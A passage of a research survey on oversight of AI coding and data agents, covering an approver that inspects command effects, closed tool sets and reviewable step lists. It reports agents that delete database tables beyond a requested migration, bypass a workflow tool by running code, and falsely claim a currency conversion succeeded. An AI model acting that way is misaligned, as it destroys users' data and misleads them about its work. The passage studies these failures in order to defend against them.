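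In one test, a user asked for a database migration, a routine change to the structure of a database. The agent's command also deleted three tables. Claude Code's automatic permission system allowed the command. Caper's summary showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration.

The researchers measured the benefit on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed a file. They paired each task with a harmless one that had the same request and command, so an approver reading only these could not tell the two apart. The table shows how one approver model performed when given different information.

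| Information for the approver | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | none |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it also blocked most of the harmless commands. A person who received so many false alarms would probably stop reading them.

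Caper had the lowest rate of harm among the existing systems in the comparison. With Claude Code's automatic system, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. With YoloFS, which stages changes and shows them to the agent, 35.3% did, because the agent often did not undo the damage. On a second benchmark of 682 programming tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems and 19.7% with no approval.

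Overhead was low on that second benchmark. The median summary was 0.9 kilobytes, about a paragraph of text, while the raw trace was 62.5 kilobytes. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the summary. The sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command and 1.5 seconds for each blocked one. Each task cost $0.019, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without the summary and $0.006 with no approver.

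Wu and colleagues built the first benchmark themselves by extending Zhong and colleagues' tasks, and corrected the scoring of the second, although Caper also came first under the original scoring. Each system attempted each task once. The approver was a language model, so the study does not show how well a person would do with the same summaries. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the sandbox. With the network off, a request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would fail and appear in the summary as an attempted connection. But if an agent needs a cloud provider for its ordinary work, that connection has to stay on, and someone would still have to decide which requests to allow.

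Caper would probably have approved the analyst's script, because its approver looks for effects that go beyond the request. Deleting 50 cancelled orders was part of the request, and skipping the conversion added no extra effect. A diff in the summary could still have helped her, but only if she compared it with everything she had asked for.

### A wrong idea of what was wanted

All these methods compare the result with something that someone wrote down, such as a request, a test or a control total. If that is wrong, a wrong result can pass the check. The analyst asked the agent to remove the cancelled orders, and the count of 950 rows confirmed that it had. But if she wanted them removed only from the dashboard, and the accounts department still needs the 50 rows to pay refunds, then the agent deleted needed data and the check still passed. Similarly, if the company converts each order at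 the rate on the day of sale, then $97,000 is wrong, and her control total contains the same mistake as her request.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) measured how many wrong answers get past automatic checks in a system that answers business questions from a database. The checks rejected none of 140 correct queries, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in a separate validation set. One reason is that the checks before and after each query use the same written definitions of the company's figures, so an error in a definition can pass both.

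The researchers' own checkers have this limit too. Sauron disagreed with the human graders in 65 cases, and in 62 of them the disagreement was about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. Cuadron and Gupta note that their hidden tests measure correctness against fixed tests, not against what a user intended. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem by using a working program as the specification, but an analyst who wants something new has no such program.

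More checks of the same kind will not fix a mistaken request. Someone who uses the result for a different purpose might notice the mistake, such as the person in accounts who opens the file to pay a refund and cannot find the order.

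## Narrower tools in place of free code execution

Checks on a result come after the agent has finished, and somebody has to think of each one. Designers can also limit what the agent can do. The analyst's step tool offered named operations, but the agent could also run Python, so it could still reach the orders file when the step tool failed. A narrower design removes the option to run Python.

### How a closed set of operations works

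The designer defines a list of operations, such as "remove rows" or "convert currency", and the parameters each one takes. The harness gives the agent only these operations, so the agent has no shell, interpreter or general tool for writing files. The agent still interprets the request and chooses the steps, but it does not write the code that carries them out.

When the agent calls an operation, the harness checks the parameters before anything changes, for example that the column exists and the exchange rate is a number. The operation then runs code that the designer has already written and tested. The tool adds a step to the user's list with the operation's name, its parameters and, in a good design, the number of rows it changed. The tool produces the final table by applying the steps in order to the original file, so the user can delete a step and have the tool recompute the table without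 it.

A programmer has to review a "convert currency" tool only once, whereas every new script needs its own review. The analyst can rely on that review and only has to judge whether the step is the one she wanted.

*Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis* (Lee, Jourdain and colleagues, 2026) applies this division of labour to ParaView, a program for visualising scientific data. The model turns an engineer's question into a sequence of ready-made analyses, then explains the numbers they return. It cannot call nonexistent functions or leave out a stage inside an analysis, both common faults in generated visualisation scripts. It can still choose the wrong analysis, in which case the program runs without an error but returns results for a different question.

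To prevent this, the researchers gave the model a file of expert knowledge about which analyses suit which questions. The file did not affect the model's choice of tools, which was already reliable. It raised the accuracy of the model's interpretation of the results from 0.41 to 0.91, but only when the model received just the relevant entry. Ready-made operations had made the numbers dependable, but the model still needed separate help to interpret them.

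### DataFlow-Harness

The most complete example is DataFlow-Harness, which He et al. built around Claude Code. It is for pipelines that process text data, for instance by filtering out poor documents or generating questions and answers. A pipeline is a diagram of steps, called operators, with arrows that show where the data goes next.

Before each of the agent's turns, the platform adds the current pipeline and a catalogue of the available operators to the prompt. The agent also gets written guidance, called skills, on how to assemble pipelines. It can add, remove or connect operators and change their parameters. The platform checks each change and saves it only if the connections do not form a loop and each operator produces the fields that the next one expects.

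The chat and the visual editor work on the same saved pipeline. When the platform accepts a change from the agent, it immediately updates the editor. When the user changes a parameter or moves an arrow by hand, the platform saves that too, and the agent gets the new version at the start of its next turn. The agent therefore does not have to rely on old messages to know what the pipeline looks like.

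He and colleagues tested the system on 12 data-processing tasks, running each one ten times with Claude Opus 4.7. They compared it with two versions of Claude Code that wrote free-form Python scripts and with a version that had the fixed operations but no written guidance.

| How the agent worked | Successful runs out of 120 | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free scripts | 110 (91.7%) | $0.95 | 191 seconds |
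| Free scripts, with access to the platform's source code | 113 (94.2%) | $0.46 | 116 seconds |
| Fixed operations, no guidance | 100 (83.3%) | $0.32 | 106 seconds |
| Fixed operations and guidance | 112 (93.3%) | $0.26 | 96 seconds |

The full system and the better of the two script versions differed by one run. The fixed operations alone did noticeably worse, and nearly all of that loss came from three tasks whose procedure the operator descriptions did not explain. On those three tasks, 29 of 30 runs succeeded with the written guidance, compared with 18 of 30 without it. On four simple tasks, such as renaming a field or filtering by length, the agent succeeded every time with or without the guidance.

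The cost figures cover only building a pipeline, not writing the operators and the guidance. The platform already had operators for the kinds of tasks tested, so the test gives little evidence about requests that need a missing one. The results show that an agent can work this way without failing much more often, but the benefit to the person who reads the steps is still an assumption, because He and colleagues did not test whether users could understand or repair the pipelines. They also list lineage, reuse and recovery among the things that still need direct evaluation.

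### The orders example with fixed operations

Suppose the analyst's agent can use only the step tool. Her import and duplicate removal are steps 1 and 2. The agent again looks for "Euro", although the file uses "EUR", and the tool accepts the value.

| Step | Operation | Parameters | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Remove rows | status is "cancelled" | 50 of 1,000 rows removed |
| 4 | Convert currency | from "Euro" to dollars, at 1.10 | 0 of 950 rows changed |

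The dashboard still shows $95,000, and the agent may still say that it converted the 200 euro orders. But the analyst can see the mistake in step 4 without any programming. The checks in DataFlow-Harness would probably not have stopped this step, because they compare the structure of the data and "Euro" is ordinary text. A stricter tool could check the value against the column and report that the column contains only "USD" and "EUR", and the agent could then correct the call before running it.

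| Failure | What happens with fixed operations only |
|---|---|
| Bypassed workflow | Impossible, as long as no operation accepts code and the agent has no other access to the file |
| Change without a record | Impossible inside the tool, which writes the entry itself |
| False report of success | Still possible, but the step list contradicts it |
| Code the user cannot review | No new code to review, but the user has to judge the steps |

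The step tool can still return an error. The agent can then correct the call, try another operation, or stop and tell the analyst, so she knows the job is unfinished.

The main remaining failure is a wrong step that the tool records accurately. If the agent enters a rate of 1.01 instead of 1.10, the tool will report 200 changed rows and the dashboard will show $95,200. Every check passes because 1.01 is a valid number. The analyst can catch the error only if she reads the parameter and remembers the rate she asked for.

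She may also have asked for the wrong thing. If the accounts department still needs the 50 cancelled orders, she can easily restore them by deleting step 3 from the list. The tool then recomputes the table, and the dashboard shows $102,000 with the euro amounts still converted.

An answer can mislead even when every step is correct. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026) describes a public-health officer who asks for the average level of nitrogen dioxide in each borough of a city. The averages may be correct, but they reflect where the city put its sensors rather than where people breathe the air. Someone who did not know how the city had placed the sensors could not discover this from any list of operations.

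### Plans compared with free Python

DataFlow-Harness adds steps one at a time, but an agent can also write a complete plan, which a program then checks and carries out. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) compares such plans with free Python for the specialised job of editing the files that hold a language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A BrainSurgery plan lists operations such as copy, delete, scale and compare, along with the weights they apply to. In one example, combining two models into a larger one took 54 lines of Python and 25 lines of plan.

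They gave four agent models five editing tasks on three different target models, at three levels of reasoning effort and with two repeats. This came to 360 sessions in which the agent had to write a plan and 360 in which it had to write Python. A separate program then compared every finished file with the correct one. (In 360 more sessions, the agent could choose among other existing tools.)

| | Three Claude models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
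|---|---|---|
| First run worked, plan | 99.3% | 72.2% |
| First run worked, Python | 96.3% | 98.9% |
| Length of plan compared with Python | 43% | 55% |
| Time compared with Python | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| Cost compared with Python | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |

All the sessions eventually produced a correct file, but they differed in how much trouble the agents had producing it. The Claude models did slightly better with plans. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse with them, although its first-run success with plans rose from 60% at the lowest effort to 83% at the highest. The agents knew Python from training but had to learn BrainSurgery from its documentation during the session. For the Claude models, excluding the time spent on the documentation reduces the factor of 2.1 to 1.4.

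Independent plans for the same task also resembled each other more than independent Python scripts did. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the median similarity was 0.35 for plans and 0.08 for scripts. This could help reviewers, because someone who has read one plan for a task would recognise more of the next than they would with scripts.

The experiment did not show any such help, though. New agent sessions judged finished plans with 94.2% accuracy and finished Python scripts with 95.0%. They rejected every defective plan and script, so the test was too easy to reveal an advantage in finding defects. Barmina and colleagues lacked the resources for a study with people, and they warn against treating the agents' results as evidence about human users.

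Some plans are also too long to review by reading, even when each line is simple. A method that removes individual neurons from a model, for example, can require a plan of about 160,000 lines.

### Restricting an agent to one general tool

In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested the opposite restriction. They took away all the agent's usual tools, including the editing tool, and left it with one that runs Python and shell code. They compared this with the agent's normal tools, and with a shell plus tools for reading and searching files. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did 93 computation tasks and 100 bug fixes three times under each condition.

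| Tasks and agent | Cost of the single code tool compared with the cheapest alternative | Difference in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, Claude Code | 24.6% lower | none |
| Computation, Codex | 6.7% lower (not significant) | +2.5 points |
| Bug fixes, Claude Code | 14.4% higher (not significant) | −1.7 points |
| Bug fixes, Codex | 19.9% lower | +0.3 points |

None of the differences in pass rate was statistically significant. The restriction mostly affected cost, and the effect depended on the agent. Codex saved money on bug fixes because it combined several look-ups in one script and printed less text. Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, so it generated about 40% more text. Most of its extra cost came from bugs that at least one set-up failed to fix, and on tasks that every set-up passed, the extra cost fell to 4.1%.

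An earlier SWE-agent study found that agents with purpose-built tools solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks than agents with a bare shell. That advantage seems to have disappeared with stronger models, so a designer who looks only at pass rates and cost now has a reason to drop the editing tool. But the agent then makes every file change through a script, and such changes do not appear in review displays or many checkpoints. Yang, Yu and Desell did not measure this effect. Their results can also support keeping the editing tool, since it puts edits on record and apparently does not reduce the number of tasks solved.

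The comparison is less strict for Codex because it has no setting to switch off its editing tool. The researchers instead told it in the prompt not to use the tool. It complied almost completely, with four recorded edits in the runs they audited, compared with 344 under normal conditions.

### The tasks that do not fit

A closed set of operations fails when a task needs one that the designer left out. *PrepBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. It uses 306 tasks from a weekly series of exercises for Tableau Prep, a commercial program in which people prepare data by connecting visual steps. Each task has a reference solution built from ten fixed operators, such as join, filter, sort and remove duplicates, plus a script operator that can hold up to 1,500 characters of code.

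The reference solutions use the script operator in 14.4% of the tasks, typically to take apart complicated text or handle unusual dates. An analyst with ten such jobs, each with an independent 14.4% chance of needing a script, would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.856¹⁰) of needing at least one. Since a typical solution has about 20 steps, one missing operation can block a job that the tool could otherwise do.

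The true figure could be higher or lower. A language model drafted the reference solutions, and the researchers accepted any that gave the right output, so a more patient designer might have avoided some of the scripts. But the exercises were written for users of a visual tool, and ordinary office data may fit such a tool less well.

Adding a script operator solves these tasks but brings back the original problem. The faulty conversion in the orders example would easily fit into 1,500 characters.

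Models also had difficulty expressing their work in these operators. Xu and colleagues gave ten models correct Python code and asked them to translate it into a workflow. The best, GPT-5.1-Codex, succeeded in 67.7% of the tasks. Most of the failed workflows did not run, and no model produced a workflow that ran but gave a wrong table in more than 13% of the tasks. A user would notice most of these failures, unlike the failure of the script that converted nothing. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and He and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones with good guidance do considerably better.

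### The disagreement over general code

Bechard and colleagues argue that coding agents are useful because they have general tools. They cite the "Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods tend to beat carefully engineered structure as computers improve. Someone has to write and maintain a tool catalogue, and it can always lack an operation that a user needs. On the platform where their catalogue had 83 tools, GPT-5.4 completed 18.5% of the tasks with the catalogue and 77.0% with a terminal.

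The gap was much smaller on the platform with only seven tools, which can read, create, change and delete any kind of record. GPT-5.4 completed 62.8% of the tasks there with the tools and 70.0% with the terminal. But broad operations make the log less useful. "Update record 4417" gives the analyst less information than "remove cancelled orders", and an agent can do more damage with the broader operation. "Run code" would be the broadest operation, because its single parameter can contain anything.

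In *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis*, Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) prefer constrained code execution, particularly for non-technical users, who may not notice silent errors. Their system, Talk2Data, answers spoken or typed questions about a table by writing Python code, which the user can see. The code runs in a sandbox with a short list of permitted libraries and no access to files or the network. The system got 46 of 48 test tasks right, but the researchers accept that the restrictions sometimes cause a task to fail.

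This sandbox would have stopped the script from overwriting the analyst's orders file, but it would not have prevented the wrong total. Al Awad and colleagues say that users can verify a result by looking at the code, but that does not help the non-technical users for whom they recommend the restrictions.

Much of the disagreement is about how to weigh unfinished jobs against unnoticed errors. Suppose an analyst has 100 jobs, and the agent gets 6% of the jobs it completes wrong whether it writes free code or uses a closed set of tools. Suppose also that she notices 40% of the errors in free code and 80% of the errors in a list of steps. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. With free code, 6 jobs go wrong and she misses 3.6 of the errors. With a closed set that cannot do 14 of the jobs, about 5 of the remaining 86 go wrong and she misses 1. The closed set therefore leaves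 her with about 2.6 fewer unnoticed errors but 14 unfinished jobs. It is the better choice if an unnoticed error is more than about five times as bad as an unfinished job, which is plausible for payroll and less plausible for exploring data out of curiosity.

Nobody seems to have measured the share of errors that non-programmers notice under each design, which is the most important number in this calculation. Bechard et al. and He et al. scored only the agent's output.

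### Forms between raw code and plain language

Several systems give the agent more freedom than a closed set of tools does and still let the user inspect its work. *DA-Studio*, by Liu, Zhang and Fan (2026), is the closest of these to free code execution. Its agent writes and runs its own code in a sandbox, while a web page shows each action and the intermediate files. Users can edit the code and rerun it. The intermediate files are probably the most useful part for someone who cannot read code but can see that amounts in a table have not been converted.

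A plain-language account is easier to read but can leave things out. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study missed serious flaws even when the account was accurate. Virk and Liu suggest that diagrams might work better for these users, but they add that good diagrams are hard to generate for complex tasks.

Operation cards are a compromise between the two. Each card shows one step, its purpose and its parameters. Xu and colleagues asked 16 people with experience in data preparation to judge whether solutions were correct, presenting some as code and others as cards. The participants were right in 85.4% of cases with cards and 72.9% with code. With only 48 judgements for each format, the difference is six answers and could be due to chance. Nine participants preferred the cards for inspection and four preferred the code. People without such experience might gain more from the cards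 because they would understand less of the code, but the study did not include any.

Cards can also reveal decisions that the user didn't know the agent had made. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a request involves a list of conference registrations with duplicate attendees and doesn't say which entry to keep. An agent that writes a script has to choose one, perhaps the latest or the one with the highest fee, and the choice is hidden in the code, whereas a card shows it as a parameter. Such gaps in requests cause many errors. GPT-5.1-Codex wrote correct code for 85.3% of the tasks when the request was unambiguous, and for 54.9% when it had to find and ask about the ambiguities itself.

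*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* gives the agent a fixed set of operations for arranging and filtering data, much like those of a pivot table. When the user selects a claim in the agent's answer, the interface shows the steps and results behind it. In the orders example, selecting the claim about 200 converted orders would have shown the user a step that changed no rows.

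Another option is to let the agent work freely and reconstruct the steps afterwards. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes Trace2Flow, which identifies the operations in the log of a finished run and turns them into a workflow that the user can inspect and run again. Because this workflow is a reconstruction, it may differ from what the agent did, as the difficulties in PrepBench suggest. But the user can run it on the original data and compare its output with the agent's. If the outputs differ, either the translation or the agent's work needs a closer look.

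A script step inside a list of fixed operations is safer if the tool clearly marks it as a script and applies stricter checks to it. The tool can run the script on a copy of the data and count the changed rows itself instead of relying on the agent's code for the numbers. In a 20-step workflow with one script, the analyst could read the other 19 steps on her own, and either check the script's output against a control total or show the script to a programmer.

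A coding agent can also build the fixed operations instead of doing the work through scripts. *Scrub Data* (2026) describes researchers who were cleaning data from several scientific studies and had to choose six of the fifteen remaining individuals in each study. They had Codex add a selection function to their own visual tool, then chose the individuals by hand. For each change, the tool shows a summary and prompts the user for their name and a reason. It saves the change as code and can undo the most recent change.

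New operations still contain code the agent wrote, and a bug in one will affect everyone who uses it. But a user can test an operation once, on a case with a known answer, before it touches real data. The analyst could test it on a single €100 order, which should come back as $110.
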